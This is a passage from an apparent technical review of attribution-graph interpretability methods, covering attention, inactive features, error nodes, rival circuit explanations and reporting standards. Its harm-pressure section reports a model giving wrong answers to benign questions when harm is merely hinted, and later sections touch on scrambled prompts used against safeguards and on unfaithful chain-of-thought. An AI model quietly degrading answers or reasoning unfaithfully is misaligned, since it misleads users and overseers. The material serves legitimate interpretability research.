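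### Positions compete for attention

A high score doesn't guarantee a position much attention, because softmax divides a fixed total among the positions. Suppose the three options in a multiple-choice question have scores of 2, 4 and 2. Option B gets 79% of the attention the three receive. If something raises A's score to 5, B's share falls to 26%, although B's own score and all its feature pairs are unchanged. To explain why a head attended to B, a researcher may need to explain why it didn't attend to A. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores for every position, but they have to search by hand for the feature pairs that kept a competing position's score low.

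*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the competition between tokens for a head's attention. Its method, ACC++, uses no transcoder. It splits each head's query-key matrix into separate channels and treats whatever one earlier component writes into one channel as a candidate cause. It ranks the candidates by their effect on the actual attention weight, then removes them one at a time, recomputing the softmax, until the weight falls below a threshold. Removing the resulting set would stop the head from attending to that token, so the method amounts to a necessity test for a single act of attention.

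On the Mary and John task in Gemma 2 2B, the average ACC++ circuit had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for its predecessor. Franco and colleagues also labelled the signals automatically, and counted a label as meaningful if a judge model matched it to strongly activating text more often than to random text. By this modest standard, 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma. Each node is a whole head or layer, which is coarser than a feature. ACC++ is best at explaining why a head attended to a particular word, which an attribution graph does not show.

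### The same head on other text

A label based on one prompt can be misleading, because attention heads often do something broader or quite different in other text. In *HeadVis* (May 2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues introduced a tool that shows what a head attends to across a wide range of text, together with its feature pairs. They used it on one of the heads that had selected the answer in multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that activated the head most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to retrieve whatever content the model has marked as relevant, such as a correct answer, a category label or a speaker in a dialogue. The researchers' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

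Another head did have several functions. It linked line breaks, pieces of long words, and the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. The feature pairs for years seemed to explain how it linked those two tokens, and they were consistent with a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Feature pairs can therefore give a plausible explanation of the head's attention on one prompt but fail to predict its attention on another.

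The tokens alone also do not always show why a head attends to a particular word. One head picks out the odd one out. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed five cities and a country, it attended more from the country to the one foreign city than to any other city. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a". An earlier head had put a Zambia feature on that "a". When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

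In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in June that the website Neuronpedia already offered HeadVis for 37 open models and more than 36,000 heads.

### Transcoders for attention

A more ambitious remedy is to replace attention with sparse features, as transcoders do for MLP layers. In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, described a set of transcoders for every part of GPT-2. In each layer, one learns features for the queries and another learns features for the keys, and together they have to reproduce the attention pattern of every head:

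$$\hat{S} = \frac{\hat{\mathbf{q}} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{k}}}{8}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{q}} = \mathbf{b}_q + \sum_i a_i\, \mathbf{u}_i, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{k}} = \mathbf{b}_k + \sum_j a_j\, \mathbf{w}_j$$

The vectors **u** and **w** are what each feature adds to the head's query or key. About 10 to 20 features are active per token on each side, so a score breaks down into roughly 100 to 400 feature pairs, which are far easier to inspect than 10,000.

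The research group OpenMOSS has added attention features to attribution graphs. According to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), Neuronpedia can now draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention features appear as separate nodes, and clicking one shows the query and key features that made it attend.

These replacements bring back the problem of mechanistic faithfulness, since a learned attention feature may select its targets differently from the original heads. Luger and colleagues also point out that each feature in the OpenMOSS method writes in a single direction. A behaviour like "copy whatever word you find" requires writing in many directions, so the method has to split it across many features.

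### Harm pressure

The clearest demonstration of a cause that acts through attention is a preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025). The researchers wrote 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

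Guessing would give about the same average score. A model that deliberately chose the wrong option every time would score close to 0%, so the average alone suggests interference more than consistent deception. The researchers tested three explanations.

One hypothesis was that the model still knows the right answer under harm pressure. The test used the "correct answer" feature as a proxy for what the model takes to be true. The feature was weaker than usual but was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases, so the model seems to have still known the right answer in most cases.

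The heads that normally fetch the correct option were themselves often attending to the wrong one. It was therefore wrong to suppose that attention had fetched the right answer and something later in the model had flipped the choice.

The feature pairs supported the remaining explanation, that refusal features interfere with those heads. "Need an answer" queries still attracted attention to "correct answer" keys as usual, but a second set of pairs counteracted this. The researchers call the query feature in these pairs "refuse and redirect", because in other text it is active when the model responds to a harmful request by offering something safer. The key features detect harmful phrases. On a typical answer-selecting head, the interaction between "refuse and redirect" and these key features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. "Refuse and redirect"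 had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features, which would have been the more obvious target.

Steering the "refuse and redirect" feature negatively raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Steering it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is strong evidence that the feature works through attention. An ordinary attribution graph has no arrow for this route, so a researcher who ranked features by their influence in such a graph could have discarded the feature that mattered most.

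### Is the refusal feature necessary?

The harmful statement lowered accuracy by 51.9 percentage points, and the intervention recovered 44.9 of them, or about 87%. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the recovery, since damage doesn't usually make a model answer questions correctly. The result is therefore much better evidence than an experiment in which an answer only disappears.

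Negative steering still isn't a clean test of necessity, because it pushes against the feature's effect as well as removing it. The study gives no result for setting the feature to zero. If that also returned accuracy to about 93%, the feature would be necessary for most of the failure. If accuracy rose only to, say, 60%, negative steering would be overriding other causes too.

Suppressing "harm detection", the other half of the pair, on the right answer did not consistently restore accuracy. Under the formula, it should have worked as well as suppressing "refuse and redirect", because a pair contributes nothing when either member is off. Making the *wrong* answer look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, but this required steering at more layers, starting earlier. Anthropic suggests that several features across many layers may detect harm, and found that the unexplained error interacts with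 the refusal feature in ways it hasn't characterised. The evidence that "refuse and redirect" is a bottleneck is therefore much stronger than the evidence about its inputs.

Nobody has tested whether the feature is sufficient. The formula predicts that switching on "refuse and redirect" in a question with no harmful content will do little through this route, because the key features it needs are off. Switching it on together with "harm detection" on the right answer should lower accuracy.

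With steering, the model still answered about 7% of the questions wrong, and the "correct answer" feature favoured the wrong option in about 7% of cases. If these are the same questions, the account would be nearly complete; otherwise, some other mechanism is probably involved.

The base model, which Anthropic had not yet trained to act as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. Later training must have either created the mechanism or connected an existing one to these questions. Related feature pairs also appear when users list medical symptoms or ask for a fake invoice, so the mechanism may extend beyond multiple-choice questions.

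### Features that matter because they are off

In the harm-pressure study the refusal feature was active, so it could be found. But if a behaviour occurs because a feature was suppressed, a graph that shows only active features leaves out that cause.

Lindsey and colleagues met this problem when they studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents an answer instead of declining to answer. Features for familiar names suppress the model's "can't answer" features, so the graph for a question about Michael Jordan can show how the model reached "basketball", but not why it answered at all.

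Suppose the wording of a question adds 4 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, and the Jordan features subtract 6. The total is −2, which is below the threshold, so the feature's activation is zero. Every arrow out of the feature is then zero, and the software leaves the feature out of the graph. If a researcher ablates the Jordan features, the total rises to 4 and the "can't answer" feature switches on. The model may then refuse to answer, although a researcher reading the graph would have expected only a weaker preference for basketball.

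If an ablation has a much larger effect than the graph predicts, or a different kind of effect, the researcher should check whether the ablation activated any features that were inactive before.

Ameisen and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". Once the Batkin prompt has revealed a "can't answer" feature, the researcher can add it to the Jordan graph and see which arrows suppressed it.

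This works only for someone who already suspects that familiarity matters. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, and one attraction of attribution graphs is that people can explore a graph without a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the example, removing the Jordan features would activate the "can't answer" feature, so the Batkin prompt would not be needed. But if two familiar names in the prompt each suppressed that feature strongly enough, it would stay inactive when the features for only one name were removed.

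Inactive features also complicate the usual tests of necessity and sufficiency. Ablating a "can't answer" feature to zero on the Jordan prompt changes nothing, because it is already zero. To test whether the feature must be inactive for the model to answer, the researcher has to turn it on, ideally at the strength it has on the Batkin prompt, and see whether the model stops naming a sport.

A keep test can also err in the opposite direction, by making an incomplete set look sufficient. Suppose the chosen set contains features that promote "basketball" but not the ones that suppress "can't answer". Setting everything outside the set to zero also turns off the "can't answer" feature, so the test wrongly attributes that suppression to the set. Leaving that feature free to respond while ablating everything else outside the set would reveal that the suppressing features are missing.

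### When error nodes fill the graph

Ameisen and colleagues also gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capitals, beginning "Write an office macro TAhT SEaRChEs fOS", which it refused. The graph showed refusal features at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. These have no incoming arrows, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to whatever the model had recognised in the text.

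A transcoder learns from ordinary text, so it is likely to do badly on unusual text, whether or not the model understands it. This limitation matters for safety work because people who want to get round a model's safeguards have good reason to write strange prompts.

The same request in normal spelling would probably give a more readable graph. That graph could suggest which features to look for, but it wouldn't show that the model handled the garbled version in the same way. A researcher could test the error nodes directly by replacing the unexplained activity at the garbled words with that from a run on a harmless garbled request. If the refusal disappeared, the researcher would know that the cause was in those error nodes, but not what it represented.

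Attribution graphs can also be built from neurons, and a graph that includes all of them has no reconstruction error. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used neurons to trace expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B. A language model filtered the candidates down to neurons that plausibly concerned distress or apology. This makes the graph readable, but a filter of this kind will tend to favour the expected explanation and leave out causes that seem unrelated to it.

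### Reading the scores before the graph

The replacement score and the graph completeness score can reveal gaps due to error nodes, but not the other two gaps. In the "Aunt Sally" graph, the direct path starts at a token of the prompt, so it counts as fully explained. A suppressed feature contributes no influence, so leaving it out does not lower either score. Both graphs could therefore score close to 1 without showing the cause that matters.

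A perfect replacement score is easy to get. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that the complete set of MLP neurons scores 1.0, because nothing is left over. But a graph with so many nodes is close to unreadable, so a score means little unless the number of active units is also given. When the study compared methods with about 10 to 100 active units, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but another type of transcoder did not.

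An average can also hide an error in the one place that matters. Here are invented figures for a refusal like the one above:

| Where the influence on the refusal starts | Share |
|---|---|
| Readable words and the markers around the request | 0.70 |
| Garbled words | 0.02 |
| Error nodes at the garbled words | 0.28 |

The replacement score is 0.72, which is better than the 0.61 that Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features reached on an ordinary prompt. But most of the 0.72 comes from parts of the prompt that any request would share. The influence that starts at the garbled words totals 0.30, and 0.28 of that, or 93%, is error. The explanation relies on the path from those words, so the useful figure is the score for that path, which is 7%.

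## Whether the explanation is unique and holds on other prompts

Even if a set of features passes the necessity and sufficiency tests, a different set that supports a different explanation might pass them too, and the original set might fail on a reworded prompt. The features' labels could also be wrong, because ablating a feature has the same effect whatever people call it.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

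Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network, which they trained to compute XOR, had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They ran every possible piece of it on its own, and 85 of them gave the right answer on all the test data.

Next they worked out what each neuron in these circuits could be computing. A neuron's activation is a continuous number, so describing the neuron as a logic gate requires choosing which values count as 1. Suppose the activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if all values above 0.25 count as 1, and AND if only values above 0.75 do. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

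Intervening on the network didn't identify a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They copied those neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another, and counted a match as perfect if the output always changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This is a bigger problem for attribution graphs than the 85 circuits, because replacing Texas features with California ones is a very similar experiment.

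No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

These counts probably overstate the problem for a well-tested feature set. The 85 circuits only had to pass a keep test, so some may differ by a single idle connection, and a necessity test would have ruled out any circuit that left a working backup outside it. Training one network on several logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, and language models learn far more than four tasks. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but ask anyone who thinks so to explain why the problem would disappear at scale.

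### Does it matter which explanation is right?

An explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it seems good enough for someone who only wants to change "Austin" to "Sacramento", even if other explanations work equally well. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics with different underlying entities and identical predictions, and don't have to choose between them. But someone who wants to know whether disabling a set of features has removed every route to a dangerous answer needs more, because a rival explanation may describe a route that still works.

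Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a later paper from the same group, proves this for the case where two units, A and B, both copy an input *x* and either unit is enough to produce the behaviour. The circuits {A} and {B} are the same size, and swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so neither circuit is simpler.

A different experiment does separate them. If *x* is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. Someone who thinks B is the whole circuit would predict 0. Only the circuit containing both units predicts the result of every such intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also shows that if at least one candidate explanation is exactly right, adding tests can only shorten the list of candidates that fit perfectly. But in a language model, nobody knows in advance which interventions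 will separate the candidates. If two sets still fit after testing, the paper recommends reporting both.

### Comparing with random networks

The paper takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. The equivalent check in interpretability is to run the whole method on a network with random weights, which can't contain the mechanism. If *B* random networks give *k* scores at least as high as the real one, then

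$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

This comparison can overturn a conclusion. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of the language model BERT. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 randomised versions of BERT.

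Those were classifiers. A fair version of the test for an attribution graph would probably need new transcoders trained on each randomised model, which would take a lot of compute. It would still be worth doing once for a small model, because earlier work cited in the paper found apparently interpretable autoencoder features in randomly initialised language models. Readable features alone are therefore weak evidence of a mechanism.

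### Statistical tests for circuits

Random sets of features from the same model are a cheaper comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned it into formal tests and added three stricter ones:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance on the same prompts.
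- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

They applied these tests to six circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that researchers built into a model | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence (induction) | fail | pass | pass |
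| Documentation of code | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

In the equivalence and independence tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a fail. A circuit passes if the test finds no difference or no relationship, which is more likely with little data, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a real difference or relationship. About 20% of the connections in the Mary and John circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for years, could also be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

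The looser tests check whether a circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and the usual 5% significance level, it has to beat at least 96 of them to pass. The Mary and John circuit and the circuit for years were significantly more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the full model's connections. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random 90% of the connections will usually leave out something essential.

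The necessity results for these same two circuits were odder. Replacing activity throughout the whole model did less damage than replacing it only in the circuit when the replacement values came from an altered prompt, but not when they were zero. One likely reason is that replacing everything makes the model process the altered prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes two prompts in one computation. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

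So these circuits are much better than chance but far from exact.

### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces" for this reason and leave methods for merging graphs from many prompts to future work.

The twelve "during" prompts that Ameisen and colleagues wrote show how difficult merging could be. No feature was active on all twelve, so no single feature in that transcoder can be necessary for "during" on every prompt. A researcher who studied only one prompt could find a feature that was necessary there and label it "say *during*", but that label could be wrong for most of the other prompts.

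This may mean that the model has several mechanisms for producing "during", or that it has one that the transcoder splits into many narrow features. A direct test would be to collect the "say *during*" features from six of the prompts, find the direction they share in the residual stream, and remove that direction on the other six prompts. If "during" became much less likely there, the split would probably come from the transcoder.

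Sometimes the model itself does seem to use different circuits for different prompts. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), an early version of Franco and colleagues' work on attention, traced a separate circuit for each Mary and John prompt that three models got right. It reports that no single circuit covered the task, and that the circuits clustered by prompt structure. The method used no transcoder, so feature splitting can't explain the result. The clustering suggests that a sensible middle course is to make a claim about one kind of sentence and test it on new sentences of that kind, since an average over mixed sentences could describe a circuit that the model never uses.

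### Weights that hold for every prompt

Another approach is to skip the prompts and read the connections between features directly from the weights. The virtual weight between a source feature *s* and a later target *t* is the part of an arrow's weight that doesn't pass through attention, so it is the same on every prompt:

$$V_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot \mathbf{e}_t$$

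As before, **d** is what the source writes at each layer and **e** is the pattern the target reads.

Millions of features share a residual stream with only thousands of dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature, many had no clear relation to games.

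Their partial remedy weights each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

$$\text{TWERA}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\, a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{s \to t}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. This correction made the list for the game feature much more readable, but it also moves some tiny virtual weights to the top merely because their features often occur together. It also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always succeeds in switching another off, the two are never active together, so the formula gives their connection a value of zero.

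### Telling useful weights from interference

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, August 2026) examines interference in a real language model. The researchers trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and added a transcoder with 4,096 features. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs gave about 331 million virtual weights.

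They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Its *helpfulness* is how much the prediction loss rises, on average, when they remove it, so a weight with negative helpfulness makes the model worse.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It usually has little effect, because other parts of the model strongly suppress "utions". Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second.

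A large weight can also mislead when another input cancels its effect. One feature is active mainly at line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from token positions. Attention supplies an almost equal and opposite input for each position, so position has little net effect on the feature, although the weights alone might suggest otherwise. The feature relies on attention to detect code, and negative weights from other kinds of blank space keep it from responding to them.

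Large weights aren't always interference. For example, a feature for Chinese text had sensible connections whichever way the researchers ranked them. Overall, the weights with the highest effectiveness were overwhelmingly helpful, but in the middle of the range effectiveness couldn't separate helpful weights from harmful ones.

Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The remaining weights were still far too many to read. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but this is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They doubt that a better score would help much and think the units need to change.

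For now, this favours tracing one prompt at a time. Researchers originally traced individual prompts to avoid interference, and the study found no readable description of even a one-layer model that could replace those traces. Helpfulness also takes too much computation to simply apply to a large model.

### A correct set with the wrong story

An ablation test changes a number inside the model without using the feature's label. So every feature in a set could be necessary and correctly connected even if the explanation built from their labels is false.

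The addition feature that Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled is an example. On 36+59, a feature for "6 plus 9" and a feature for "any sum ending in 5" would both be active, and ablating either could spoil the last digit. But the labels imply different methods. With the wrong label, "any sum ending in 5", the graph seems to show the model going straight from the two digits to the last digit of the answer, whereas with the right label it shows the model first looking up a particular pair of digits and later combining the results of such lookups.

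The direct method is impossible in a single step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. Writing *h*(*x*, *y*) for that input, measured from the threshold, we get

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature for sums equal to 5 would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the "6 plus 9" features provide.

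One extra prompt, such as 22+33, can distinguish the two labels, because a "sum ends in 5" feature should be active on it and a "6 plus 9" feature shouldn't. Researchers can test other labels by writing prompts on which a feature should be active under one label but not under another. Outside arithmetic there is rarely a complete list of cases to check, so the choice of label depends on which alternatives someone thought to test.

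### Checking reasoning from the shape of its graphs

In October 2025, researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh tried to detect mistakes in a model's written reasoning from the structure of its attribution graphs, which requires graphs from different prompts to have something in common. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with per-layer transcoders and built a graph for each reasoning step. They summarised each graph as a list of numbers, such as how many features were active in each layer, how influence was spread among them and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on these numbers to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

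Below, accuracy (AUROC) is the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the false alarms when the classifier is set to catch 95% of the mistakes.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Right steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
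| True-or-false logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |

The other methods used the model's confidence or its internal activity, so graph structure seems to contain extra information about mistakes. But the false alarms rule out most practical uses. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong. In 10,000 steps, the classifier would catch 19 of the 20 mistakes but also flag about 7,900 correct steps.

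The patterns also differed greatly between tasks, so a classifier trained on arithmetic can't be assumed to work on logic. The classifier relies on a graph's overall structure rather than on what its features mean, so classifying steps correctly wouldn't show that two steps shared a mechanism. It may also partly detect steps that the transcoders reproduce badly. Zhao and colleagues corrected some faulty steps by intervening on individual features, which is better evidence of a causal link, though they describe those experiments as exploratory. They think the method needs too much computation for routine checking.

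Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, note that it is also limited to short reasoning. They look for a different fault, written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. To reduce computation, they trace only a few tokens in each sentence, choosing those where the model was uncertain and where a change altered what followed. They then compare the sequence of graphs with the model's representations of the sentences. The method outperformed earlier detectors on four datasets. However, the labels in those datasets come from observable signs of unfaithful reasoning, so a high score isn't direct proof that the graphs captured the model's real process.

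### What a report should state

A researcher who draws a graph only to get ideas doesn't need to document all this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its own recommendations for the same reason. Once someone claims that a set of features explains a behaviour, other people need enough detail to judge the claim. Here is an invented example for a study of state capitals:

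| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts tried and discarded | 40 tried, 10 kept; error nodes blocked the other 30 graphs |
| Held-out prompts | features chosen on 5 prompts, tested on the other 5 and on 50 new ones |
| Measure | logit of the right capital minus logit of the state |
| Set size | 30 features, of which 23 have labels |
| Ablation value | average over prompts about other states; no negative steering |
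| Where the change applied | a range of layers fixed in advance |
| What stayed intact | attention and error nodes; scores also given with error nodes ablated |
| Controls | 100 random sets matched for layer, position and strength |
| Results | necessity and sufficiency separately, with the spread across prompts |
| Label tests | 20 new prompts for each label, written to separate it from its closest rival |
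| Other explanations | a second set of 25 features also passed |

Published graphs are usually successes, so readers need to know how many prompts the researcher discarded and why. The method worked on only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and readers who didn't know this would judge their examples very differently. If the researcher discarded 30 prompts because error nodes blocked their graphs, the claim covers only prompts that the transcoder handles well. Prompts discarded because the interventions failed are evidence against the explanation and belong in the results.
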